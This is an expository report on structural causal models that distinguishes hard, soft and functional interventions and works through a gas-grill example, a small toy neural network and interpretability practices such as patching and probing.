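# Hard, soft and functional interventions on structural causal models

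## Structural causal models, and a neural network read as one

A structural causal model describes a system mathematically in terms of causes and effects. It has a set of variables and, for each variable, a function called a mechanism that computes its value from the values of other variables. The geneticist Sewall Wright developed early versions in the 1920s, using equations to relate the quantities and a diagram of arrows to show the direction of influence. Economists, engineers and social scientists built similar models, and in the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl worked them into a general theory.

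The model is causal because a user can change one mechanism, leave the others as they were, and work out what happens. Such a change is called an intervention. A hard intervention replaces the mechanism with a constant, a soft intervention replaces it with another function, and an interventional computes the new mechanism from the old one. Interpretability researchers often make such changes to neural networks, though they usually call them patching, ablation or steering, and it isn't always obvious which type of intervention each one is.

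### Variables, mechanisms and solutions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. Four variables come from outside the model: whether the gas is connected (0 or 1), where the knob stands (0 to 3), whether someone presses the igniter (0 or 1) and whether there is meat on the grill (0 or 1). Three equations give the rest:

- gas level = gas connected × knob
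- flame = gas level × igniter
- meat cooked = flame × meat on

If someone connects the gas, turns the knob to 3, presses the igniter and puts the meat on, the gas level is 3, the flame is 3 and the meat is cooked to 3, meaning well done.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) define the general case without probability, because the neural networks they have in mind are deterministic. Each variable X has a range of possible values. A total setting assigns a value to every variable in the model, and a partial setting assigns values to only some of them. The mechanism of X, written F_X, takes a total setting and returns one value for X. Formally, every mechanism takes every variable as an argument, even X itself, but in practice its output doesn't depend on most of them. The variables it does depend on are the parents of X. More exactly, Y is a parent of X if changing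 Y alone, with all the other variables held at some values, can change the output of F_X. The knob is a parent of the gas level. It is not a parent of the flame, because turning the knob while the gas level and the igniter are held fixed doesn't change the output of the flame's mechanism. The mechanisms therefore determine the arrows of the causal diagram, so the arrows don't have to be specified separately.

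A solution is a total setting v that satisfies every mechanism, meaning that the value of each variable X in v equals F_X(v).

Authors differ slightly on how to treat variables whose values come from outside the model. Many call these variables exogenous and the ones the model computes endogenous. Geiger and colleagues use a single class, give each input variable a constant as its mechanism, and replace that constant to run the model on a particular input. The difference is mostly a matter of convention, but under theirs, giving a model an input is already an intervention.

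A model is acyclic if following the arrows from parent to child never leads back to the starting point. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) proves that every acyclic model with finitely many variables has exactly one solution for a given input. Because there are no cycles, one can list the variables so that parents always come before their children. The first variable has no parents, so the input determines its value, and each later value can be computed by substituting the values already found. If there were a second solution, the first variable on the list where the two differed would have the same parent values in both, so its mechanism would have to return the same result in both, which is a contradiction.

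A model with cycles can have no solution, or more than one. Geiger and colleagues give an example with two variables, a digit X and a true-or-false variable Y. Let X be 6 if Y is true and 0 if Y is false, and let Y be true exactly when X is at most 5. There is no solution, because if Y is true then X is 6, which makes Y false, and if Y is false then X is 0, which makes Y true. If Y is instead true exactly when X is greater than 5, there are two solutions, X = 6 with Y true and X = 0 with Y false.

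Intervening on a cyclic model can eliminate its solution or create additional ones. Bongers and colleagues construct a cyclic model with a single solution, in which holding the first variable at any value other than zero leaves no solution, and holding the second at a value above 1 leaves two. Hard interventions can't cause this problem in acyclic models, because setting a variable to a constant only removes the arrows into it, and removing arrows can't create a cycle.

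### Observing and intervening

Structural causal models are needed to distinguish seeing a value from setting it. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, explains the difference with a disease and its symptom. Let x be the severity of the disease, y the severity of the symptom and u everything else that affects the symptom, and suppose y = βx + u. Algebraically, we could also write x = (y − u)/β, which looks as if the symptom caused the disease. The equals sign therefore has to mean an assignment, in which x and u determine y and not the other way round. Data on how often the disease and the symptom occur together won't settle the direction, because the same joint distribution is compatible with a world in which curing the symptom cures the disease and with one in which it doesn't.

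Pearl writes do(x) for setting the variable X to the value x. This operation replaces the function that normally determines X with the constant x and keeps every other function. Solving the modified model gives the result of do(x). This assumes that the functions are autonomous mechanisms, meaning that changing one leaves the others the same.

In the grill example, suppose the gas is connected and the igniter pressed. A cook who notices a low flame can conclude that the gas level is low and the knob is at 1. But a cook who makes the flame low by other means, such as the encyclopedia's kerosene and match, can't infer the gas level or the knob setting from the flame. If the knob is at 3, the gas level stays at 3 even though the flame has been set to 1, and the meat comes out rare. An intervention on a variable changes only what is downstream of it, so the variable's new value is not evidence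 about its usual causes, as an observed value would be.

A randomized drug trial is an attempt to do this physically. Normally a patient's education and health insurance affect whether the patient takes the drug. In the trial a coin flip decides, which cuts the arrows from education and insurance to taking the drug, and the patient's body works as before.

### The network as a causal model

A neural network is a long calculation whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are set by training. A neuron is one unit of that calculation. It typically takes a weighted sum of earlier numbers and applies a simple function to it, and the result is the neuron's activation. A layer is a group of units that take the preceding activations as input and together produce the next vector of activations. A forward pass is one run of the whole calculation from input to output. In a transformer, the kind of network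 behind today's language models, the residual stream is the vector that runs through all the layers at each position in the text, and each layer adds its output to it.

A neural network can be read as a structural causal model whose variables are the activations and whose mechanisms are the operations between them. The architecture and weights fully determine these mechanisms. The parents of an activation are the numbers that feed into it, and the network's input takes the place of the exogenous variables. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write in *The Hydra Effect* that "the compute graph is the causal graph". Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a small feedforward example with input X, hidden layers H1 = f1(X) and H2 = f2(H1), and output Y = f3(H2). Randomness enters only through the choice of inputs or, in networks that use noise internally (such as diffusion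 models), through extra input variables that carry the noise.

A feedforward network has no cycles, so the result about unique solutions applies. The forward pass carries out the steps of the substitution argument, and the full set of activations from one run is the solution. In a language model, an activation at a later position in the text is never a parent of one at an earlier position.

The causal model here is a model of the network's own calculation. McGrath and colleagues explicitly don't claim that networks form causal models of their training data or learn to reason about causes, which would be a separate and much harder claim. The researcher also chooses the variables. Treating each neuron as a variable and treating a whole layer's output as a single vector-valued variable are both correct ways to describe the same calculation.

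### What exact access gives, and what it doesn't

In medicine or economics, nobody knows the functions. Pearl's theory is designed for that situation. It leaves the form of the equations open, treats many background factors as unmeasured, and provides methods for working out which effects one can still estimate from data and some causal assumptions. Without an experiment, those assumptions rest on judgment, however much data one collects. A doctor also can't observe the same patient on the same day both with and without the drug.

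A researcher who has a neural network's weights can look up every mechanism, record every activation in a run, overwrite any of them, and repeat the run on the same input with everything else unchanged. McGrath and colleagues call this situation "almost the opposite" of most causal analysis in the real world. The researcher can calculate the effect of an intervention directly, without estimating it. For example, a small network in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) is given the input (0, 1). Its two hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94, and its output is −1.2. Setting the first hidden value to 1.34 changes the output to 0.48, which flips the network's answer because the task counts an output above zero as "true".

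Observation still falls short of intervention, even when one can observe everything. A common way to observe a network is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from the activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained probes for the sentiment of a sentence on each layer of BERT, an older language model, and then on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. On the trained model, the probes at every layer did far better than guessing. But at no layer was the result statistically distinguishable from the results on the random copies, which had learned nothing about sentiment. A successful probe shows that the label can be predicted from the activations, but whether the network uses that information is a causal question. I think *Dead Salmons* is right to treat these as different claims.

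Too few interventions can also leave doubt. The same work gives a small example in which an input X is 0 or 1, two internal variables A and B both copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of A and B is 1. If B is fixed at 0, the output is still correct for every input, which suggests that only A matters. Fixing A at 0 instead suggests that only B matters. Setting A to 1 when X = 0 changes the output to 1, which should not happen if only B matters. The matching test on B rules out the explanation with A alone, leaving only the one in which both paths matter. It is easy to see which interventions to try in this example, but choosing them in a large network is an open problem, and the individual weights have no obvious meaning that would help.

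### A small network to work with

The rest of the discussion uses one network, small enough to do by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden activations, h1 and h2, and one output, y:

- h1 = x1 + x2
- h2 = x1 − x2
- y = h1 + 2 × h2

The parents of both h1 and h2 are x1 and x2, and the parents of y are h1 and h2. The weights are the coefficients in h1 = x1 + x2, h2 = x1 − x2 and y = h1 + 2h2. The neurons only take weighted sums, to keep the arithmetic simple. The base input is the one the network is running on, and the source input is another input from which a researcher may take values.

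| | x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Source input | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

Even here, the change in y observed alongside a change in h1 can differ from the effect of setting h1. If the network is only run on inputs where x2 is 0, then h1 and h2 both equal x1 and y equals three times x1, so y rises by 3 whenever h1 rises by 1. It would be wrong to read that 3 as the effect of h1, because raising h1 by 1 while holding h2 fixed raises y by only 1. The other 2 comes from h2, which rises by the same amount as h1 on these inputs.

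Suppose a researcher runs the base input and changes h1 from 4 to 3. The value of h2 stays at 2, because h1 is not one of its parents, and y drops from 8 to 7. The researcher could have made this change in several ways, such as fixing h1 at 3, making it copy x1, or subtracting 1 from the original sum. These three methods give the same result on the base input, but on the source input they give outputs of 1, −1 and 0 respectively, so they are different changes to the model.

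## Hard and soft interventions, which replace a mechanism

Of the three changes to h1 just described, fixing it at 3 is a hard intervention, making it copy x1 is a soft one, and subtracting 1 from the original sum is an interventional. A researcher can make the first two changes without knowing the old mechanism. Researchers built most of the theory of causal inference around hard interventions, and they still disagree about what "soft" covers.

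### Setting a variable to a constant

Geiger and colleagues define a hard intervention as a partial setting i of a finite set of variables I. Applying it to a model M produces a new model, M_i, in which variables outside I keep their mechanisms. Each variable X in I gets a mechanism that returns the value i assigns to X, whatever total setting it receives.

Pearl's do-operator is the same operation in a model with random background factors. Pearl demonstrates it on three equations:

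- z = f_Z(u_Z)
- x = f_X(z, u_X)
- y = f_Y(x, u_Y)

Here x could be the treatment a patient receives, y the patient's response, and z a characteristic such as age that affects how much treatment the patient gets. The u terms are background factors. Under do(x0), the second equation becomes x = x0. P(y | do(x0)) is then the probability of response y in the modified model, which is the share of the population that would respond that way if everyone received x0. A common measure of whether the treatment works is the difference between the average response under do(x0) and the average response under an intervention that sets a different dose.

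A hard intervention removes every arrow into its target, because it replaces the target's mechanism with a constant function, which doesn't depend on any other variable. The arrows out of the target remain, because they depend on the mechanisms of its children, which the intervention doesn't change. In Pearl's example, intervening on x removes the arrow from z to x but keeps the arrow from x to y.

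If the background factors are independent of each other, the original model's joint distribution is a product with one factor for each mechanism, P(z) × P(x | z) × P(y | x). The intervention do(x0) replaces the mechanism for x, which removes the middle factor and sets x to x0 in the rest, leaving P(z) × P(y | x0). Pearl calls this the truncated factorization.

On the example network's base input, (3, 1), setting h1 := 3 gives y = 7, as before. x1 and x2 are no longer parents of h1, but both still affect y through h2.

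The idea of a hard intervention is older than Pearl's notation. In *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions*, Correa and Bareinboim (2020) trace it to econometrics, where Haavelmo introduced it in 1943 and Strotz and Wold took it up in 1960. Correa and Bareinboim call these interventions atomic. Other authors call them surgical, ideal or structural, though these terms don't always mean quite the same thing.

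### Replacing the function with another function

A soft intervention on a set of variables replaces each variable's mechanism with a new function. In Geiger and colleagues' definition, the new function, like the old mechanism, takes a total setting and returns a value for its variable.

One soft intervention is h1 := 2 × x2. On the base input, x2 is 1, so h1 is 2 and y = 2 + 2 × 2 = 6. On the input (0, 1), h2 is −1, so the soft intervention gives y = 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0, while the hard intervention h1 := 3 gives y = 1. The soft intervention sets h1 to 2 on both inputs because x2 is 1 in both. On the source input (1, 2), x2 is 2, so it sets h1 to 4.

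| Input | h2 | Unmodified | h1 := 3 | h1 := 2 × x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | h1 = 4, y = 8 | h1 = 3, y = 7 | h1 = 2, y = 6 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | h1 = 1, y = −1 | h1 = 3, y = 1 | h1 = 2, y = 0 |
| (1, 2) | −1 | h1 = 3, y = 1 | h1 = 3, y = 1 | h1 = 4, y = 2 |

In the column for h1 := 3, h1 never changes, and y varies only because h2 does. With h1 := 2 × x2, h1 changes with x2. On the source input, the hard intervention has no visible effect because h1 would be 3 without it. The mechanism is still different, as the other two rows show.

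Every hard intervention is also a soft intervention, one whose function is constant. For any single input, a soft intervention on one variable of a deterministic, acyclic model gives the same activations as some hard intervention. For example, the soft intervention h1 := 2 × x2 matches h1 := 2 on the input (3, 1) and h1 := 4 on (1, 2), but no single constant matches it on both. An experimenter therefore can't tell from one run which type of intervention produced it.

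Whether an intervention is hard or soft also depends on which variables the researcher has chosen to describe the system with. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that multiplies two whole numbers and a coarser model that records only whether each number is even. The product is even if at least one of the two numbers is. Suppose the mechanism that copies the second number from its input is replaced with one that doubles the input. In the detailed model this is a soft intervention, because the second number still varies with its input. In the coarse model it is a hard one, because the second number is now always even. The same thing happens on the example network if the inputs are whole numbers. The intervention h1 := 2 × x2 lets h1 vary but makes it always even.

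### Drawing the value at random

In a stochastic intervention, the new mechanism draws the target's value from a probability distribution. The distribution can be the same for everyone or depend on other variables.

Suppose a researcher flips a fair coin before each run on the base input and sets h1 to 3 or 5. The output is then 7 or 9, with an average of 8, which is also the unmodified network's output. Someone who looked only at averages would conclude that the intervention had done nothing, even though it changes the output on every run.

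In *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, de Aguas and Jullum (2026) write a stochastic intervention as an ordinary function with one extra input, a random number between 0 and 1. The function returns the smallest value whose cumulative probability is at least that number. For the coin flip, it returns 3 if the number is at most 0.5 and 5 if it is larger. Once the random number is known, everything else is deterministic. On this reading, a stochastic intervention is a soft intervention with an added noise variable. It fits a framework without probability as long as that noise counts as one of the model's inputs.

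The most familiar case is a randomized trial, which Correa and Bareinboim describe as a stochastic intervention that assigns each of two treatments with probability one half, regardless of the patient's characteristics. They also explain why a trial can stand in for the do-operator even though it doesn't set the whole population to one value. Treatment depends only on a coin flip, so the people who get treatment x don't differ systematically from those who don't, and their responses follow the same distribution as everyone's would under do(x). In the coin-flip example, all the runs in which the coin gave 3 have y = 7, which is also the result of h1 := 3.

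That shortcut fails when the new mechanism has parents. If we apply h1 := 2 × x2 to the three inputs in the table, h1 is 2 in the runs on (3, 1) and (0, 1). Their outputs are 6 and 0, with an average of 3. The hard intervention h1 := 2 on all three inputs gives 6, 0 and 0, with an average of 2. The averages differ because selecting runs by the value of h1 also selects them by x2.

### Where the terms come from

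The vocabulary grew out of work with different aims. In *Causal Discovery from Changes*, first presented in 2001, Tian and Pearl (2013) wanted to learn the direction of causal arrows from changes that no experimenter makes, such as natural disasters, epidemics and labor disputes. They define a mechanism change at a variable as a change in its conditional probabilities given its parents, while every other variable's conditional probabilities stay the same. A controlled experiment that fixes a variable at some value is a special case, and other outside influences "may be milder".

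Tian and Pearl built on the work of the economist Kevin Hoover, who in 1990 tried to use mechanism changes to infer which of two economic variables drove the other. If the money supply drives employment, a reform that changes how the money supply is determined should leave the probability of each employment level given the money supply unchanged, but alter the probability of a given money supply given employment. Tian and Pearl generalized this asymmetry: a mechanism change at X can shift the distributions only of X and the variables downstream of it. So if a sudden mechanism change at X shifts the distribution of another variable Y, then Y is downstream of X.

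Eberhardt and Scheines (2007), in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, distinguish hard from soft interventions differently. They model an intervention as an extra variable that has no causes, is either on or off, and has a single arrow into its target. When a structural (hard) intervention is on, it breaks all the other arrows into the target and alone determines the target's probability distribution. A parametric (soft) intervention leaves those arrows in place and changes only how the target depends on its parents. In one of their examples, a person's income is raised by $10,000 a year, but it still depends on the person's education and parents' income.

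They use "hard" for structural and "soft" for parametric interventions, and see the two as ends of a continuum. By this definition a coin flip is hard because it cuts the arrows into the target, even though the target's value isn't constant. If "hard" means setting a constant, as it does in this report, the coin flip is soft. The two definitions agree in a model without randomness, because the only way to set a variable there without using its parents is to make it constant. Geiger and colleagues leave probability out, so they can treat "structural" as another word for "hard". They connect "parametric" with interventionals rather than treating it as another word for "soft". The $10,000 raise shows why, since the new income can't be calculated without the old one.

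Correa and Bareinboim bring these cases together under the idea of a regime, which they take from earlier work by the statistician Philip Dawid. A regime is a specification of which mechanism is in force for a variable, and an indicator, written σ_X, records it. They distinguish four types:

- idle, which leaves the mechanism as it was
- atomic, which replaces it with a constant
- conditional, which replaces it with a deterministic function of other observed variables
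- stochastic, which replaces it with a probability distribution that may depend on other observed variables

*A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013) explains that the indicator is a parameter that determines which joint distribution applies, not a random variable. We can therefore ask what would happen if a hospital adopted a new protocol without assigning a probability to its adoption.

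"Conditional intervention" has two meanings in this literature. Eberhardt and Scheines mention it as another name for their parametric interventions, which keep all the original arrows into the target variable. Correa and Bareinboim use it for interventions that may remove all of those arrows and add new ones.

### Adding and removing parents

The conventions differ most on whether a soft intervention may change the target's parents. Geiger and colleagues allow any function of any variables, so the new mechanism can drop old parents and add new ones, including variables downstream of the target. In *General Transportability of Soft Interventions* (2020), Correa and Bareinboim also let the new parents differ from the old, but exclude descendants of the target. Massidda and colleagues let a soft intervention drop parents but not add any. In *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge* (2025), D'Acunto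 and Battiloro acknowledge that soft interventions could add causal relations, but consider only those that leave the parents unchanged.

The table shows which of four replacements for the mechanism of h1 count as soft interventions under each rule. Its columns run from the most permissive rule to the strictest.

| New mechanism for h1 | Any function | No descendants as parents | No new parents | Same parents |
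|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + 3 × x2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 × x2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| h2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| y | yes | no | no | no |

The replacement 2 × x2 drops x1, so it breaks one of the two arrows into h1 and keeps the other. It is therefore neither structural nor parametric in Eberhardt and Scheines's sense, but somewhere in the middle of their continuum.

Copying h2 is harder to classify. In the original network h2 is x1 − x2, so h1 := h2 and h1 := x1 − x2 give the same activations on every input. On the base input, both set h1 to 2 and y to 6. But h1 := x1 − x2 is soft under all four conventions, while h1 := h2 is not soft under the two stricter ones, because it needs an arrow from h2 to h1 that wasn't there before. The new arrow makes h1 := h2 a different change to the model, and the difference shows when someone also intervenes on h2. If h2 is set to 0 on the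 base input, the network with h1 := h2 outputs 0, because h1 becomes 0 as well, whereas with h1 := x1 − x2, h1 stays at 2 and the output is 2.

Making h1 copy y creates a cycle. The equations h1 = y and y = h1 + 2 × h2 can both hold only if h2 is 0. On the base input, h2 is 2, so there is no solution. On the input (1, 1), h2 is 0, so every value of h1 gives a solution. Correa and Bareinboim's ban on descendants prevents this problem by keeping an acyclic model acyclic. Massidda and colleagues' rule also prevents it, because it allows no new arrows.

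Permitting new parents also complicates the theory. A hard intervention only removes arrows, so the resulting diagram is always part of the original. Pearl's do-calculus, his set of rules for calculating with the do-operator, relies on this. A soft intervention that adds parents can connect two variables that were unconnected in the original diagram. Correa and Bareinboim's replacement, the σ-calculus, therefore requires checks on the diagrams of both regimes whenever a calculation moves from one to the other. They report that Pearl and Robins overlooked this in a classic example from a 1995 paper and reached a wrong conclusion.

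There is a smaller disagreement about whether setting a variable to a constant counts as a soft intervention. A constant removes every parent, so under D'Acunto and Battiloro's rule a hard intervention is a separate type and not a special case of a soft one. Tian and Pearl assume that a mechanism change leaves the parents alone, and they can consistently count fixing a variable as a mechanism change because they read the parents off a fixed diagram. An arrow in their diagram permits dependence without requiring it, so a conditional probability that is the same for every value of the parents is still formally a function of them. Geiger and colleagues call a variable a parent only if it can make a difference, so part of the dispute over soft interventions is about the definition of "parent".

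Geiger and colleagues' convention is the most convenient for neural networks, and "soft" has their meaning from here on. A researcher who edits a forward pass can make an activation depend on anything the network has already computed, even if the architecture has no arrow there. However, this convention requires a separate check that an intervention doesn't create a cycle.

### Treatments that are not constants

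Hard interventions isolate the effect of a variable. For example, social pressure and education affect whether people smoke, and may affect their health in other ways. Comparing do(smoking) with do(no smoking) removes the influence of these factors on who smokes, so the difference in lung cancer rates is due to smoking alone.

However, do(no smoking) describes a world in which nobody smokes, and no government could bring that about. Correa and Bareinboim consider a more realistic policy, in which stricter rules and higher taxes cut smoking among people under 21 by 90%. Suppose that 30% of people with a certain set of risk factors smoke. Under the policy, 3% of those under 21 would smoke, and the figure for older people could stay at 30%. This is a stochastic intervention that adds age as a parent of smoking. In the original diagram, age affects smoking only through the risk factors, but under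 the policy it also has a direct effect. Once calculated, the 3% is an ordinary probability, though the 90% cut is defined relative to the old mechanism.

Their example of a conditional intervention concerns a school where motivated students sign up for after-hours tutoring. The school considers making tutoring compulsory for students with low grades and closing it to everyone else. In the new mechanism for tutoring, previous grades replace motivation as a parent. Setting tutoring to a constant can't represent this plan, because do(tutoring) would tutor every student and do(no tutoring) would tutor none.

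Some variables are difficult or impossible to set to a constant for other reasons. Eberhardt and Scheines point out that assigning people incomes at random would be enormously expensive, and that it would be unethical to withhold someone's normal income and give them too little to live on. Adding a fixed sum to what people already earn avoids the ethical problem. Eberhardt and Scheines also cite the philosopher John Campbell, who argued that a structural intervention on a mental state is impossible. An experimenter can make someone believe something, but the belief will still depend on what the person believed and experienced before. If it didn't, it would be questionable whether this was still the same person.

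Knowing the effects of hard interventions still helps to predict the effects of soft ones. In *General Transportability of Soft Interventions*, Correa and Bareinboim prove that one can write the effect of any atomic, conditional or stochastic intervention as a weighted sum over hard interventions. The weights are the probabilities with which the new mechanism chooses each value, given the values of its parents. They must be applied separately for each combination of parent values, not to the average effect. Suppose half of the school's students have low grades, and tutoring would raise their grade average by 0.4 points and do nothing for the others. The plan tutors exactly the half who benefit, so it raises the school's average by 0.2 points compared with no tutoring. Multiplying the average effect of tutoring, which is also 0.2, by the half of students who are tutored would give 0.1, which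 is too low.

The same paper shows how this works when the data come from several places. A hospital wants to know how many patients would survive under a new protocol with two treatments in sequence. After the first treatment, some patients develop a secondary condition that affects whether they get the second. Two other hospitals have run trials under their own protocols. One differs from the first hospital in its survival pattern, and the other differs in its rate of the secondary condition. Neither trial is enough alone, but the hospital can take the rate of the secondary condition from one and the survival rates from the other, then combine them using the treatment probabilities specified by its new protocol.

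### Finding the arrows

When the causal diagram is unknown, soft interventions can sometimes reveal it with fewer experiments than hard ones. Randomizing a variable shows what it affects but removes the evidence of what affects it. Eberhardt and Scheines give an example in which A and B both cause C. If a researcher randomizes C, the results look the same as they would if neither A nor B influenced C. The researcher needs another experiment, for instance on A, to tell the two possibilities apart.

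A parametric intervention leaves the arrows intact. Suppose X and Y have a direct causal link in an unknown direction, and a researcher adds random amounts to X. The additions will show up in Y if X causes Y, but not if Y causes X. Because these additions remove no arrows, the researcher can apply separate ones to many variables at once.

Eberhardt and Scheines calculated how many experiments suffice to find every arrow among N variables, assuming among other things that no unmeasured factor influences two of them. If each experiment can target only one variable, N − 1 experiments suffice with either structural or parametric interventions. If an experiment can target many variables at once, structural interventions need log2(N) + 1 experiments and parametric ones need only one. For 16 variables, that is 15 experiments when targeting one variable at a time, 5 with simultaneous structural interventions,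 and 1 with simultaneous parametric ones.

The count of experiments makes parametric interventions look better than they are. Analyzing the single experiment requires more statistical tests, which involve more variables at once, so it needs a larger sample. More seriously, parametric interventions don't remove the influence of unmeasured common causes. Eberhardt and Scheines found two different diagrams over three variables, each with hidden common causes, that parametric interventions on all three can't distinguish. With only two variables, parametric interventions find the right arrow despite a hidden common cause. Eberhardt and Scheines conclude that neither type of intervention is stronger in general.

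A researcher studying a neural network already has the diagram and doesn't need experiments to find it. Common causes are still a problem, because the inputs feed into many activations at once. For example, if the researcher applies h1 := 2 × x2 and runs the network only on inputs where x1 is 0, then h1 is 2 × x2, h2 is −x2, and y is 2 × x2 − 2 × x2, which is always 0. Across these runs, h1 changes while y stays the same, so the researcher might conclude that h1 has no effect on the output, even though raising h1 alone still raises y.

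## Interventionals, which compute the new mechanism from the old

An interventional is a rule for computing a new mechanism from the old one, such as "add 5 to h1". The same rule gives different mechanisms in different networks, whereas the soft intervention h1 := 2 × x2 specifies the new mechanism in full. Geiger and colleagues introduced interventionals because hard and soft interventions replace whole mechanisms, which is too blunt for changing a single feature spread over many neurons.

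### The definition

An interventional on a finite set of variables consists of one function for each variable in the set. Each function takes old mechanisms as input and returns a new mechanism for its variable. Variables outside the set keep their old mechanisms.

For the rule "add 5 to h1", let F be the old mechanism of h1 and v a total setting. Then

I⟨F⟩(v) = F(v) + 5

The angle brackets show that the argument is a function, not a value. The rule takes F, which in the example network is x1 + x2, and returns the function x1 + x2 + 5. The network then applies this new function to each input. On the base input, (3, 1), h1 is 9 instead of 4, h2 stays at 2, and y is 9 + 2 × 2 = 13. On the source input, (1, 2), h1 is 8 and y is 8 + 2 × (−1) = 6.

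Hard and soft interventions are special cases of interventionals. A soft intervention returns the same function whatever F is, and a hard intervention is a soft one whose function is constant. The interventional that returns F itself leaves the variable alone. It isn't a soft intervention, because no single replacement function would leave every network unchanged.

The definition does not limit how the rule uses the old mechanisms. An interventional on all the variables could turn a network into any other network with the same variables, and Geiger and colleagues call the full collection of interventionals "unruly". Lorenz and Tull (2023), in *Causal models in string diagrams*, define interventions almost as broadly, as any change of mechanisms that yields a new causal model over the same variables. Readers therefore learn very little about an operation from the term "interventional" unless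 they also know how the rule uses the old mechanism.

### Negating a mechanism

Geiger and colleagues illustrate all three types on a model with two variables. X is a digit from 0 to 9, and Y is true exactly when X is greater than 5. X is the input, and its mechanism returns 0 unless someone changes it, so the solution is X = 0 with Y false. They intervene on Y in three ways:

- The hard intervention makes Y true.
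- The soft intervention makes Y true exactly when X is at most 5.
- The interventional negates the old mechanism, returning true where it returned false and false where it returned true.

When X is 0, Y is true in all three cases. When X is 7, the hard intervention still makes Y true, but the soft intervention and the negation make it false. These last two produce identical models, because "not greater than 5" and "at most 5" are the same condition for a digit.

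Suppose instead that Y had originally been true when X was greater than 3. The soft intervention would still make Y true when X is at most 5, but the negation would make it true when X is at most 3, so the two would disagree when X is 4 or 5. Repeating them also has different effects, since negating twice restores the original mechanism.

Another interventional in the same example negates Y's mechanism and gives X a new one, which returns 6 if Y is true and 0 if Y is false. This produces the cyclic model described earlier, which has no solution. Both changes are needed, because negating only Y's mechanism leaves one solution, X = 0 with Y true, and changing only X's mechanism creates the cycle but leaves two solutions.

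An interventional that adds parents therefore needs the same check for cycles as a soft intervention that adds them. "Add 5 to h1" needs no check, because F(v) + 5 depends only on variables that F already depends on.

### Changing the output, the input or the function

Adding 5 to h1 lets the old mechanism run as usual, then modifies its output with another function. Lorenz and Tull call this a local intervention. They suggest imagining an agent at the variable who receives the value the old mechanism produced and processes it before anything downstream uses it. In a wide local intervention, the agent also takes into account variables that weren't parents before.

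Lorenz and Tull's example is a variant of the smoking policy discussed earlier. It gives people under 21 a 90% probability of not smoking and has no effect on older people. The agent looks at each person's age, passes on the old value for older people, and draws a new value for younger ones. The original policy, a 90% cut, would need a different agent, one who turns nine out of ten young smokers into nonsmokers. The share who still smoke would then depend on how many would have smoked anyway, whereas in Lorenz and Tull's version 10% smoke in every group of young people.

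A rule can also change the old mechanism's input. Suppose h1 keeps its mechanism but receives 1 in place of x1, while the rest of the network receives the true x1. The new mechanism for h1 is then 1 + x2. On the base input, h1 is 2, h2 is still 2, and y is 6. Setting x1 itself to 1 would also have changed h2 from 2 to 0, and y would have been 2.

Finally, a rule can rewrite the function. The rule "set every negative weight to zero" changes h2 = x1 − x2 to h2 = x1, so on the base input h2 is 3 and y is 10. An agent who sees only the old output couldn't compute the new one, because the inputs (3, 1) and (2, 0) both give an old value of 2, but the new mechanism returns 3 for the first and 2 for the second.

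An interventional acts on the function, not on the formula used to write it. "Delete the first term" is not an interventional, because it turns x1 + x2 into x2 and x2 + x1 into x1, although both formulas describe the same function. "Set every negative weight to zero" is one, because a weighted sum's values determine its weights. For example, the weight on x2 is the change in the output when x2 rises by 1.

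When an interventional targets several variables, the new mechanism of each may depend on the old mechanisms of all of them. Lorenz and Tull's rewiring interventions use this to exchange mechanisms between variables. If h1 and h2 swap mechanisms in the example network, h1 becomes x1 − x2 and h2 becomes x1 + x2. On the base input, h1 is then 2, h2 is 4, and y is 10.

### Derivation: on one model, every interventional matches a soft intervention

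The definitions have two consequences that matter for classifying experiments, and each takes only a few lines to derive.

Applied to any model M, an interventional uses M's mechanisms to compute a function G_X for each targeted variable X. This function maps each total setting to a value of X. A soft intervention is a set of such functions, one for each target, so the soft intervention that replaces each target's mechanism with G_X turns M into the same model as the interventional does. The two modified models therefore agree on every input, even after any further change made to both. The argument doesn't rely on solutions, so it also holds for cyclic models.

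In the example network, "add 5 to h1" has the same effect as the soft intervention h1 := x1 + x2 + 5 only while the old mechanism is h1 := x1 + x2. If further training changes that mechanism to h1 := 2 × x1 + x2, the soft intervention still sets h1 to 9 on the base input, but adding 5 now gives 12.

When the target is an input variable, Geiger and colleagues' convention causes a complication, because it treats a new input as itself a change to the model. "Add 1 to x1" then matches x1 := 4 on the base input and x1 := 2 on the source input, and no single soft intervention of that kind covers both. In frameworks that keep exogenous variables separate, x1 can copy an outside variable u1, and x1 := u1 + 1 then works for every input.

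### Derivation: on one input, every intervention matches a hard one

The earlier match between soft and hard interventions on a single input extends to any intervention on an acyclic model M, provided the modified model has a solution v on that input. The matching hard intervention sets each targeted variable to its value in v. The untargeted variables have the same mechanisms under both interventions, so v still satisfies them, and it satisfies the new constants because they came from v. Hard interventions keep an acyclic model acyclic, so v is the only solution under the hard intervention, and every activation is the same under both interventions.

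A hard intervention can match an interventional only if a solution exists. Geiger and colleagues' interventional on X and Y leaves no solution, so a hard intervention has nothing to match. If an intervention leaves two solutions, each matches a different hard intervention.

For "add 5 to h1", the matching hard intervention is h1 := 9 on the base input and h1 := 8 on the source input. The table shows the output y under three changes that you can't distinguish with a single run on the base input. The last column uses the retrained network, in which h1 is 2 × x1 + x2.

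| Change | Base input | Source input | Base input, retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 := 9 | 13 | 7 | 13 |
| h1 := x1 + x2 + 5 | 13 | 6 | 13 |
| add 5 to h1 | 13 | 6 | 16 |

We can distinguish a hard intervention from soft and functional ones by testing a second input, but distinguishing soft from functional interventions requires a second network. An intervention's type is therefore a property of its rule across inputs and models.

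### A test for code that edits an activation

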